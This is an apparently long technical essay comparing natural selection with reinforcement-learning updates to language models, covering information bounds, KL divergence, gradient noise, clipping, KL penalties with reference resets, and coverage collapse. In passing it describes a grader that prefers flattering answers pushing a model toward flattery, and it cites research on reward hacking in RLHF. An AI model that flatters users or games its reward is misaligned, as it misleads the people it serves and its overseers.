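At 28 years per generation, the sweep of 2,000 generations would take humans 56,000 years. A bacterial lineage that divides once a day would take five and a half years, and laboratory cultures can be several times faster. In the past 2 million years, during which the human brain expanded rapidly, our lineage has had roughly 70,000 generations, while the bacterial lineage would have had 730 million. For animals as a whole, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) estimates about 100 million generations over the past 500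 million years.

### From selection coefficients to bits

A selection coefficient describes one variant, but selection acts on thousands of genes at once. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures the combined effect in bits. It compares the probability distribution of a population's states under selection with the distribution under mutation and drift alone. The KL divergence between the two is the information that selection has put into the population. If selection determines the DNA base at each of ten positions, and chance would have made all four bases equally likely, the information is 20 bits. If selection only makes one base somewhat more common at one position, the information is a fraction of a bit.

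How much can one generation add? Consider a single member of the next generation, whose parent comes from the current one. Let x be the share of a genotype in the population and w its relative fitness. Without selection, the chance that the parent has this genotype is x. With selection, the chance is xw. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

with the sum running over all genotypes. Hledík and colleagues call C the cost of selection, because selection requires some individuals to leave fewer offspring than others. When fitness differences are small, C is about V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance in relative fitness.

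The next generation has N members, each with its own parent, and KL divergences of independent draws add up. The information gained in one generation is therefore at most

kN⟨C⟩.

Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents, and ⟨C⟩ is the average cost over the states the population might be in.

If half of a population of 10,000 asexual organisms carry a variant with s = 0.01, the variance in relative fitness is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01², or 0.000025, so C is about 0.000018 bits. Multiplying C by the population size gives a limit of about 0.18 bits for this generation.

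Comparing selection with drift gives the same answer. Selection adds 25 carriers on average, while the typical random fluctuation is 50, so selection shifts the expected count by half a standard deviation. Two bell curves of equal width that far apart have a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits. An observer who saw only this generation would find it hard to tell whether selection had acted.

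### The debate over a speed limit for evolution

Several researchers had already proposed limits on how much information selection can add, and most of their limits were far tighter. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He found that it grows in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. From this he estimated that higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

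Worden first published his limit in 1995. He measured how much selection has narrowed the range of visible traits in a species. If half the members have blue eyes and half have brown, a change to all blue adds one bit. He argued that the whole species can gain at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, where n is the average number of offspring per mating pair. If each pair in a stable population has eight offspring, two survive to reproduce, and the limit is 2 bits.

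The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought this argument to a wider audience in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He put the limit for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that it takes one death to remove each harmful mutation. He concluded that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information.

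His own simulation contradicted this, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation. Yudkowsky later explained the error in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so a single death can remove several mutations. If mating is random and the least fit half always dies, the amount of information a genome can hold is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount.

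The physicist David MacKay had found something similar in 1999. In his model, a genome is a list of G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one good position per generation. With sexual reproduction, it gains on the order of √G good positions per generation, because shuffling the parents' genes keeps producing children who differ widely in fitness.

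For example, if G is 10,000 and every position starts at random, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, so one generation gains about 40 good positions, which MacKay counts as 40 bits. Measured by KL divergence, the gain is only about half a bit, because a genome with 5,040 good positions is still quite likely to arise by chance. The gain in KL divergence grows in later generations, as the population reaches genomes that would almost never arise by chance.

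In his 2022 reply, Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines information, and that it is absurd to treat fitness as a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, however good the others are, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. Worden admits that his own proof was not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model. To show how slow he expects evolution to be, he gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2% to fitness, each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The average gain is 0.03 bits per generation, even with no time allowed for the right mutations to appear.

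The bound of Hledík and colleagues helps explain why the two sides arrived at such different numbers. If each pair has eight offspring and the population is stable, no genotype can have a relative fitness above 4, so C cannot exceed log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is Worden's limit. Kimura and Worden assumed no drift, in which case the information gained is at most C. In a finite population with drift, the limit is up to kN times higher, because selection slightly biases the choice of every parent.

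Their bound does not require fitness to be a sum, so Worden's objection to MacKay does not apply to it. But the need for parts to work together, which Worden pointed out, may still keep real species far below the bound. Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, found a large benefit from gene exchange in a model of bacteria that take up DNA from their surroundings. Like MacKay's model, theirs adds up the effects of genes, so it doesn't answer Worden's objection.

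Hledík and colleagues give the example of a human-like population with N = 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits, for which the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this much information accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and some probably reversed earlier gains. After his calculation failed, Yudkowsky still thought that about one bit per generation fit the observed pace of evolution. The one-bit limit is not a general law for sexual populations, but nobody has shown that real species gain hundreds of bits per generation.

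Part of the dispute is about what to count. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, "reproductive information", which it defines using the most compact encoding of organism types when the population matches the predictions of natural selection.

### Why weak selection on many genes is efficient

The bound is tight only when selection is weak. Hledík and colleagues give a formula for the information a new mutation has contributed by the time it reaches fixation or disappears. For s = 0.01 among 20,000 gene copies, this averages 0.14 bits, while the bound added up over the same generations is about 2.9 bits. Most of the cost of selection goes into making the mutation spread faster and more steadily than it would by drift, which no longer matters once it is fixed. For s = 0.00001, the information gained is minute but almost equal to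 the bound. At the other extreme, if only carriers of a new mutation can reproduce, it takes over in one generation and the population gains just one bit for each bit of cost.

Weak selection is also the most efficient way to keep information that mutation would otherwise erode. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes. Each gene had a better and a worse version, and every better version multiplied fitness by 1.01. The organisms reproduced in pairs and shuffled their genes freely, and each gene had a 0.05% chance of switching version in each generation. Ns was 0.4, so drift was stronger than selection at every gene.

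The simulation started with the better version at about half of the genes. After thousands of generations, selection was holding 0.088 bits per gene, meaning the better version was present about 67% of the time. Over 1,000 genes, that totals 88 bits, and holding them took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Selection strong enough to remove every harmful mutation at once would hold about one-fiftieth as much information for the same number of bits of selection per generation.

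The threshold near Ns = 1 therefore applies to a single gene. Below it, we can't predict which version of a given gene will take over, but selection can still shift the total across many genes far beyond what chance would produce. When Hledík and colleagues switched off gene shuffling, the population held less information for any given amount of selection. Stronger selection also made the genes interfere with one another, because a good version can disappear when it shares a genome with bad ones.

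The KL divergence of 0.0012 bits is for a single choice of parent. Each generation of the simulation involved 80 such choices, two for each of 40 offspring, so the figure for the whole population is about 0.1 bits. In a population of 10,000, confusing the two kinds of figure changes the answer by a factor of at least 10,000. The figure for a single choice is better for a comparison with training because it measures the change in shares from before to after selection in the same way that researchers measure how far an update has moved a policy, which is by the KL divergence between its old and new output probabilities.

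## Measuring the strength of one training step

A selection coefficient directly describes how one generation changes the shares of variants. A training step changes a model's weights, which changes its outputs, so researchers can measure its strength in more ways. They look at how far the weights move, how much the loss falls, how much the output probabilities change, or how many bits of feedback the step uses. The choice of measure can greatly affect how much stronger one step appears than another.

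### Learning rates and distances in the weights

The learning rate alone is a poor measure of a training step's strength, especially under Adam, the optimizer most language model developers use. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradients by their typical recent size, so if every gradient became ten times larger, Adam's steps would stay the same. Doubling every reward therefore has almost no effect under Adam, though it roughly doubles the strength of selection in the exponential update.

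Adam moves a weight by about one learning rate per step if its gradients all agree. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the maximum at ten learning rates under the usual settings. If the gradients are independent random noise, the weight typically moves by about 0.22 learning rates. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to match the step sizes of two optimizers. A step in a perfectly consistent direction is therefore only four or five times as long as a step of pure noise.

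The same learning rate can also work in one setup and fail in another. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, works best at about ten times the learning rate of full training. It also found that a constant learning rate was stable with large batches. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which used a batch size of 64, constant rates made the policy collapse immediately under every method tested. Raising the rate gradually at the start and lowering it over the rest of the run prevented the collapse.

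Measuring how far the weights actually move avoids some of these difficulties, but rounding can hide small movements. Models usually compute with BF16, a compact number format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with GRPO for 400 steps each, at a learning rate of 0.000003. After a typical step, about 99% of the weights were unchanged in BF16. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes add up. A weight of 0.02 would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changed.

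*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights looked unchanged even at the end of RL training, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

RL can change a model's behaviour substantially while barely moving its weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared the effect of real weight changes on a model's outputs with that of random changes of the same size. Long stretches of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, moved the weights by more than a third of their total length. On ordinary prose, this changed the outputs about as much as a random movement would have. RL moved the weights of several released models by only about 0.1%, but changed the outputs roughly 400 to 1,500 times as much as random movements of that length. SFT changed the outputs only about 5 times as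 much as random movements of the same length, but it moved the weights around 150 times further than RL, so its total effect on the outputs was still much larger.

The number of values a developer trains is no better a guide. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used fixed matrices to spread the effect of 13 trained numbers across a model with 7.6 billion weights. RL on these numbers, 26 bytes in total, raised accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. In another comparison, the untrained model already scored 88% on the same problems, so some of the gain may have come from something simple, such as formatting answers correctly. But the average over six maths benchmarks also rose, from 40% to 50%, while training every weight raised it to 55%.

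### Changes in the loss

The loss is closer to what a developer cares about, and in RL its counterpart is the average reward. Both are averages, so they can hide large changes in individual cases. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that a step size that is safe for some prompts can overshoot on others. If an update improves nine answers a little and makes a tenth much worse, the average may barely change.

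The average reward also stays the same when training shifts a model from some outputs to others with equal rewards. For example, GRPO can replace one style of correct answer with another that is just as good, as described in the section on matching quantities. A user might notice this change at once.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence between a model's output probabilities before and after a step catches such changes, whether or not they affect the reward. For a small change in the weights, δ, it is approximately

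KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each combination of weights. The toy model from the background section has one weight, so F is a single number, p(1 − p). At p = 10%, it is 0.09. The training step that moved the weight by 0.009 had a KL divergence of ½ × 0.09 × 0.009², or about 0.0000036 nats. The RL update moved the weight a tenth as far, so its KL divergence, which grows with the square of the distance, was a hundredth as large.

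The formula also applies to selection. A variant at 10% frequency with a selection coefficient of 0.01 gains about 0.01 in log-odds per generation, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0000045 nats.

For language models, the figure depends on the unit of text, such as a token or a whole answer. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the model writes. A change of 0.0001 nats per token therefore adds up to 0.1 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens.

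KL also seems to predict side effects better than the other measures. Zhao and colleagues found that forgetting (the loss of earlier skills) was more closely associated with the KL divergence from the starting model than with the learning rate or how far the weights moved. At equal learning rates, models trained with one version of Adam generally drifted further in KL than models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, even though the researchers had matched the two optimizers' step sizes.

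KL has two weaknesses as a measure of optimization pressure. It is an average over a set of prompts, so a large change on rare prompts may barely affect it. It also has no sign, so random damage to the weights raises it just as an improvement does. Measuring how hard a step pushes toward higher reward therefore requires separating the consistent part of the step from the noise.

### Signal and noise

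Suppose one weight has an average gradient of g, and the gradients from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of σ. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the noise to σ/√B. Over T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the consistent part moves the weight by ηgT. The random parts partly cancel, so they typically add up to only ησ√(T/B). The consistent part overtakes the noise after about

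T = σ²/(Bg²)

steps. For example, with g = 0.01, σ = 1 and B = 100, the noise in a single step is ten times as large as the signal. They are equal after 100 steps, and after 10,000 steps the signal is ten times as large as the noise. The learning rate cancels out.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) extends this comparison to the whole model with a quantity called the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a single weight, this is σ²/g², or 10,000 in the example. Dividing the noise scale by the batch size gives the number of steps it takes for the signal to overtake the noise.

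The noise scale also limits how much one step can achieve. If the developer always picks the best step size, McCandlish and colleagues estimate the improvement in the loss as

maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size).

In the example, a batch of 10,000 achieves half the maximum improvement and a batch of 100 achieves about 1%. The best step size is also smaller when the gradient is noisier, and a step more than twice the best size can make the loss worse. Comparing the batch size with the noise scale is like checking whether Ns is above 1, since both compare a consistent push with random fluctuation. Unlike drift, however, batch noise cannot permanently remove an option.

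The noise scale is larger for rare outputs. In the toy RL model it is (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p)), assuming the program uses the true average reward. This is about 7 when the rewarded output has a probability of 10%, and about 1,000 when the probability is 0.1%. For rare outputs it is close to 1/p, so the batch has to be large enough to contain the output about once.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises during training as the loss falls, and tends to be larger for more complex tasks. Useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands for recognising images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured the noise in GRPO on simulated control tasks, using about two million attempts to estimate the true gradient. The noise scale grew with task length.

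In language-model RL, noise can dominate the gradient even in large batches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a model on maths problems with GRPO, using between 512 and 32,768 answers per update. If a gradient is mostly noise, its length should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, and it did so almost exactly up to 8,192 answers. The model still learned well, so updates that are mostly noise can add up to a large improvement.

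### KL and clipping ranges in real runs

Training reports usually give the cumulative KL divergence from the reference model rather than the KL of each update. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes RL on models that run the same layers repeatedly. In one run, the model learned school maths, and KL rose from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In another, on harder problems, the model learned little, and KL reached only 0.003. Four more runs used a learning rate of 0.000001, and their KL was only about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate in a run that reached its target in 120 updates.

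When a report also gives step counts, we can roughly estimate the KL of a single step. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) followed a model through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. KL reached 0.022 nats per token after about 27 steps, 0.057 after about 90 and 0.083 after about 125, then levelled off. Assuming the first 27 steps were equally large, each had a KL of about 0.00003 nats per token if they all pointed in the same direction, or about 0.0008 if their directions were random. The true value probably lies between these figures.

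Clipping ranges are much easier to find than KL values, but they are a poor substitute. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical range, so a token with a probability of 10% can move to between 8% and 12% before the clip takes effect. If a token has a negative advantage but has become more likely since the program drew the batch, the clip does not limit the push to make it less likely.

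At the first update on a fresh batch, the current policy is the one that produced the batch, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Li and colleagues make only one update per batch, and in a setup like theirs, clipping can have an effect only because of delays or small numerical differences between the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them.

Clipping ranges also differ between algorithms. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric average of its tokens' ratios. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the published range for GSPO is around 0.0001, about a thousand times narrower than the usual 0.2. Even so, in an answer of 1,000 tokens, an average change of 0.0001 per token makes the whole answer about 10% more likely. With a range of 0.2, GSPO would clip almost nothing. With its own ranges,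 it clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learns more efficiently, according to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025).

A developer can convert a clipping range into an approximate KL value. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) uses an estimate of KL to decide when to clip, and a threshold of 0.07 allows ratios from 0.671 to 1.422. By the same formula, the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to a KL of about 0.02. That value applies to a single token at the edge of the range, and most tokens in a typical update stay far inside it.

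### Bits of feedback

Some researchers measure training by how much information the model receives. In pretraining, every token of text provides the right answer to one prediction. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may generate thousands of tokens, and the only feedback is whether the result was correct.

Thinking Machines estimates that RL of this kind provides about one bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task). The direction in which an episode pushes the weights depends only on the policy and the output, so all the information about how outputs are graded must come through the advantage. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however many weights the update changes.

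Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. LoRA's rank setting determines how many weights it adds. At rank 1, the lowest, it added about 3 million weights, almost ten times the number of bits. The company predicted that this would be enough, and LoRA at rank 1 did match full training. Thinking Machines also applied the estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL for 10,400 steps with 512 episodes per step. That comes to 5.3 million episodes, or at most 5.3 million bits.

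In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL is extremely inefficient because it provides so little information per token. He estimates that a model gains at most about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, while RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token on a reasoning task of 10,000 tokens and less than a millionth of a bit per token on an agent task of a million tokens. Ord expects RL to make models very skilled at the tasks companies train them on, but with less of the breadth that came from pretraining.

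The gap is even wider when a model usually fails. If the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, showing it that answer provides −log₂(0.01), or 6.6 bits. Grading one of its own attempts, as RL does, provides only 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. At a success rate of 50%, both methods provide one bit. At 0%, RL provides nothing, since every attempt gets the same reward.

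These calculations seem hard to reconcile with the success of RL, which can greatly improve a model in a few hundred steps. The best explanation is that the few bits RL provides are all about the rewarded task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern other things, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. Ord accepts that some bits matter more than others, and that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn.

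Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about SFT. An example answer contains both the reasoning that makes it correct and incidental details of wording, and SFT gives the model no way to distinguish them. In RL, the features that lead to success are associated with higher rewards across many fresh attempts, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out. When they trained only 13 numbers, RL reached 91% on the school maths problems and SFT reached 83%. This supports the argument, but not conclusively, because the SFT answers did not come from the model itself, which may also have made them harder to learn from.

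Ord's argument is strongest for skills that a model lacks entirely, because RL then has few successes to learn from. It is a much weaker argument that RL exerts little pressure on behaviour the model already shows. If a grader slightly prefers flattering answers, hundreds of thousands of graded answers can all push the model towards flattery, and that preference takes very few bits to specify. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but spreads them over everything people write about.

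Bits of feedback also don't measure how much the behaviour changes. In the toy model, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the KL divergence of the update a hundred times larger, but the batch of ten answers still carries at most about 4.7 bits of feedback. The limit on bits per generation in the previous section is a different quantity, because it concerns how far selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states.

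### One update in every measure

The runs by Li and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the measures. They trained the same 30-billion-weight model until it scored about 77% on two sets of competition maths problems. As they increased the batch size, they raised the learning rate with its square root, and the number of updates needed to reach that score fell from 200 to 6.

Suppose that in each run, the model's chance of solving a typical training problem rose from 50% to 80%, an increase of 1.39 in log-odds. Dividing that increase by the number of updates gives the average gain per update. The KL values in the table treat each answer as either right or wrong and start from a success rate of 50%. The KL divergence for complete answers must be at least as large, since it also includes changes in how the model words them.

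| Answers per update | Updates to target | Learning rate (millionths) | Feedback per update, at most | Gain in log-odds per update | Equivalent s | KL per update (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 0.7 | 512 bits | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0.000006 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 1.0 | 1,024 bits | 0.012 | 1.2% | 0.00002 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 2.8 | 8,192 bits | 0.09 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 5.7 | 32,768 bits | 0.23 | 26% | 0.007 |

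Under Adam, each update moves a typical weight by 0.22 to 1 times the learning rate. With 1,024 answers, that is at most about one millionth, or about 0.005% of a weight of 0.02.

From the smallest batch to the largest, the learning rate rises by a factor of 8, the feedback by 64, the gain in log-odds by 33 and the KL divergence by about 1,100. Someone who looked only at the learning rate would therefore greatly underestimate how much stronger the largest updates were. The ratios for log-odds and KL do not depend on the assumed rise from 50% to 80%, as long as the rise was the same in every run. They are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals and some runs overshot the target.

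The gain in log-odds is the most useful of these figures for a comparison with selection, because it converts directly into s. The update with 1,024 answers corresponds to an s of about 1.2%, slightly above the median of 0.86% for the selected human variants in the ancient-DNA study. The training run made 120 of these updates in about 12 hours, whereas 120 human generations take more than 3,000 years.

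## Adding up the steps: when weak pressure compounds

A 1% advantage can make a rare variant common, but the number of steps this takes depends heavily on the update rule. Suppose p, the share of a gene variant A or the probability of an output A, has to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. Under selection, s is 0.01. In training, the learning rate is 0.01, and A earns a reward of 1 while its only alternative earns 0. If we ignore noise and treat the small steps as continuous, the number of steps is the integral of 1/(change in p per step) over that range.

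Selection raises p by 0.01p(1 − p) per generation, so the rise takes

100 ∫ dp/[p(1 − p)] = 100 × [ln(p/(1 − p))] = 100 × 6.9 ≈ 690 generations.

A plain policy gradient with one logit per output raises the log-odds by 0.02p(1 − p) per step. That raises p by 0.02[p(1 − p)]², so the rise takes

50 ∫ dp/[p(1 − p)]² = 50 × [2 ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p + 1/(1 − p)] = 50 × 1,013 ≈ 51,000 steps.

Nearly all of this comes from the term 1/p, which is 1,000 at the start. GRPO's division by √(p(1 − p)) cancels part of the delay:

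50 ∫ dp/[p(1 − p)]^1.5 = 50 × [2(2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p))] = 50 × 63 ≈ 3,200 steps.

| Part of the rise | Selection | Policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 230 | 45,200 | 2,200 |
| 1% to 10% | 240 | 4,700 | 700 |
| 10% to 50% | 220 | 700 | 300 |
| Whole rise | 690 | 50,600 | 3,200 |

Between 10% and 50%, the slowest rule takes only about three times as long as the fastest, so selection is a fair guide to how quickly RL strengthens behaviour that a model already shows often.

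The GRPO figure also assumes groups large enough to contain A. When A has a probability of 0.1%, a group of 16 outputs lacks it 98% of the time, and the update from such a group is zero. When A appears once, the standard deviation within the group is about 0.24 instead of 0.03, so dividing by it enlarges the update much less. With groups of 16, the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about 12,000 steps on average instead of 2,200.

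### Why small KL divergences add up to a large one

A developer who adds up the KL divergence of every update can badly underestimate how far the policy has moved. If A has a probability of 50%, raising its log-odds by 0.01 produces a KL divergence of 0.0000125 nats, and 100 times that is 0.00125 nats. But 100 such updates raise the log-odds from 0 to 1, which makes the probability of A 73%. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is about 0.11 nats, nearly 90 times the sum.

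The sum is too low because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. A hundred steps in the same direction go 100 times as far as one step, so their KL divergence is roughly 10,000 times as large. Here the multiple is a little smaller because p(1 − p) shrinks as A becomes more common. If each step went up or down at random, 100 steps would typically go only ten times as far as one. The expected KL divergence would then be 100 times that of a single step, which is what the developer gets by adding up the record.

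This is consistent with the limit of Hledík and colleagues, under which the information that selection adds can grow no faster than N times the cumulative cost of selection. They compare a population under selection with one that has undergone only mutation and drift for the same number of generations. In 100 times as many generations, selection moves a variant's share 100 times as far, but drift also makes the range of shares that a neutral population might have ten times as wide. The shift is therefore only ten times as large relative to that range, and its KL divergence is 100 times as large. A policy is instead compared with its starting point, which does not spread out over time.

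Multiplying by the population size N loosens the limit further. For 10,000 asexual organisms, 0.0000125 nats per generation over 100 generations allows 12.5 nats, far more than 0.11 nats. A policy under the exponential update corresponds to an infinite population, so the limit does not constrain it.

### When steps compound

Steps of selection or training add up to a large change only if earlier gains persist. Under blending inheritance, each cross with an ordinary partner would halve an advantage, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten generations. Genes and model weights both preserve gains without diluting them, although later training on something else can overwrite the gains in a model's weights.

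The pressure also has to keep the same direction, because steps in random directions largely cancel out. In the ancient-DNA study, the TYK2 variant became more common, then lost much of that gain when selection reversed direction.

Both processes also need new variation. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how RL can run out of it through entropy collapse, in which the policy settles early on a narrow set of outputs. Sampling more randomly only delayed the collapse, so the researchers also raised the upper clipping limit, which let unlikely tokens gain more per update, and dropped prompts that the model always or never solved.

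Finally, a force that pulls the process back toward its starting point can stop the accumulation. Suppose gene A has a 1% advantage, but 0.1% of its copies mutate into B each generation and none mutate back. A's share then settles at about 90%, where selection adds copies as fast as mutation removes them. If 2% of the copies mutated, A would disappear despite its advantage. The usual counterpart in RL is a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

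### Capping each update and limiting the whole run

A cap on each update, such as a clipping range, does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the cap is relative to a reference copy of the policy, which training keeps refreshing.

Suppose every update moves the policy toward A by a KL divergence of 0.0000125 nats. About 600 updates then raise A's probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. The divergences of the individual updates add up to 0.0075 nats, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 6.9 nats, more than 900 times that sum. A tighter cap on each update would increase the number of updates needed but wouldn't prevent the shift.

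A penalty toward a fixed reference model works differently. If the training program subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average reward, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward/β).

The log-odds of A can therefore rise by at most Δ/β above their starting point, where Δ is the difference in reward. If Δ = 1 and A has a probability of 0.1% in the reference model, that probability can rise to at most about 5% with β = 0.25, or about 96% with β = 0.1. More updates bring the policy closer to this limit but not beyond it. Doubling all the rewards without changing β doubles the maximum rise in log-odds.

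*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general limit that holds for any policy. The average reward cannot exceed the policy's KL divergence from the reference model plus a constant, which is the logarithm of the average of e^reward under the reference model. In the example with A at 0.1%, the constant is 0.0017, so a policy 0.1 nats from the reference model can produce A at most about 10% of the time.

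Pan and colleagues derived this limit after noticing that reward rose slowly late in training while the KL divergence barely increased. They concluded that the fixed reference model was limiting the policy's improvement. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because both curves would also flatten if the model had nothing more to learn.

### Resetting the reference model

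If a developer replaces the reference model with the current policy, the KL divergence drops to zero and the policy can move away again. Each reset allows the log-odds of A to rise by another Δ/β. Suppose Δ and β are both 1 and A starts at 0.1%. With a fixed reference model, A cannot rise above about 0.27%. If the developer resets the reference after every stage and each stage runs to its limit, A reaches about 52% after seven stages.

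Such a series of stages reproduces selection exactly, because each stage is one exponential update with a learning rate of 1/β. With a β of 1, the selection coefficient s would be 1.72, which is enormous by biological standards. It would be about 0.01 with a β of 100.

Some developers make training gentler by penalising a model's distance from a reference model, which they periodically reset to match the current version of the model being trained. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this method while rewarding a model for shorter reasoning, because a model that changes too fast under this pressure can stop reasoning altogether. The method guards against a single large jump, but the total change has no fixed limit.

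Pan and colleagues found that reward kept growing when they reset the reference model. *Scaling Up RL*, a paper from NVIDIA, describes similar results. The researchers saw that the KL penalty could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they occasionally replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Near the end of their first run, performance on held-out problems fell. It rose again after a reset that left the rest of the setup unchanged.

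The reset may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients each time, and at later resets they changed the training data, the reward or the number of outputs per prompt. Their β was only 0.0001, so by the formula above the log-odds could shift by 10,000 for a reward difference of 1. That limit is too high to explain why the run stalled, although in a real model the penalty can still interfere with individual updates.

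*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether resets do anything that a weaker penalty would not. In theory, ten stages with resets end at the same policy as one stage with a tenth of the penalty. The researchers kept the original reference model and divided the penalty coefficient β by the stage number. This worked better than a constant β, but resets worked better still. They suggest that a moving reference keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model still scores accurately. If so, the final policy depends on the path of training as well as on the theoretical optimum.

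### Coverage collapse

A fixed reference model can also fail to protect the best outputs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) that policy-gradient training can make the best output extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse. Coverage is the average number of outputs someone would have to draw to get one with the highest possible reward.

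Suppose output A has a probability of 20% and earns a reward of 1, while output B has a probability of 50% and earns 0.99. The other 30% is spread over 1,000 bad outputs that earn 0. The average reward is 0.695, so A's advantage is 0.305 and B's is 0.295. A policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the output's probability, so it raises B's logit more than twice as much as A's. The logits of the bad outputs barely move because each is so rare.

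B therefore gains probability both from the bad outputs and from A. The average reward rises because B is far better than most of what it replaces. As B takes over, the average approaches 0.99 and A's advantage over it shrinks to about 0.01. The push to bring A back is this advantage multiplied by A's falling probability, so it is almost zero. Under selection, A would have outgrown B from the first generation.

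Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the starting model needs at most six draws on average to find a best output. During training, the number of draws needed grows exponentially as the developer demands a reward closer to the best possible, and so does the number of steps needed to recover. The researchers used exact gradients and gave every output its own logit, so neither noise nor shared weights can cause this growth.

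A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, but a weak penalty does little to counter the collapse until the best output has become exponentially rare.

Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty with repeated resets avoids the problem. If training solves each stage exactly, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one after t stages is at most

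β ln(C)/t,

where C is the average number of draws the starting model needs. With C = 6 and β = 1, about 180 stages bring the average reward within 0.01 of the best. The best outputs never become rarer than they were at the start.

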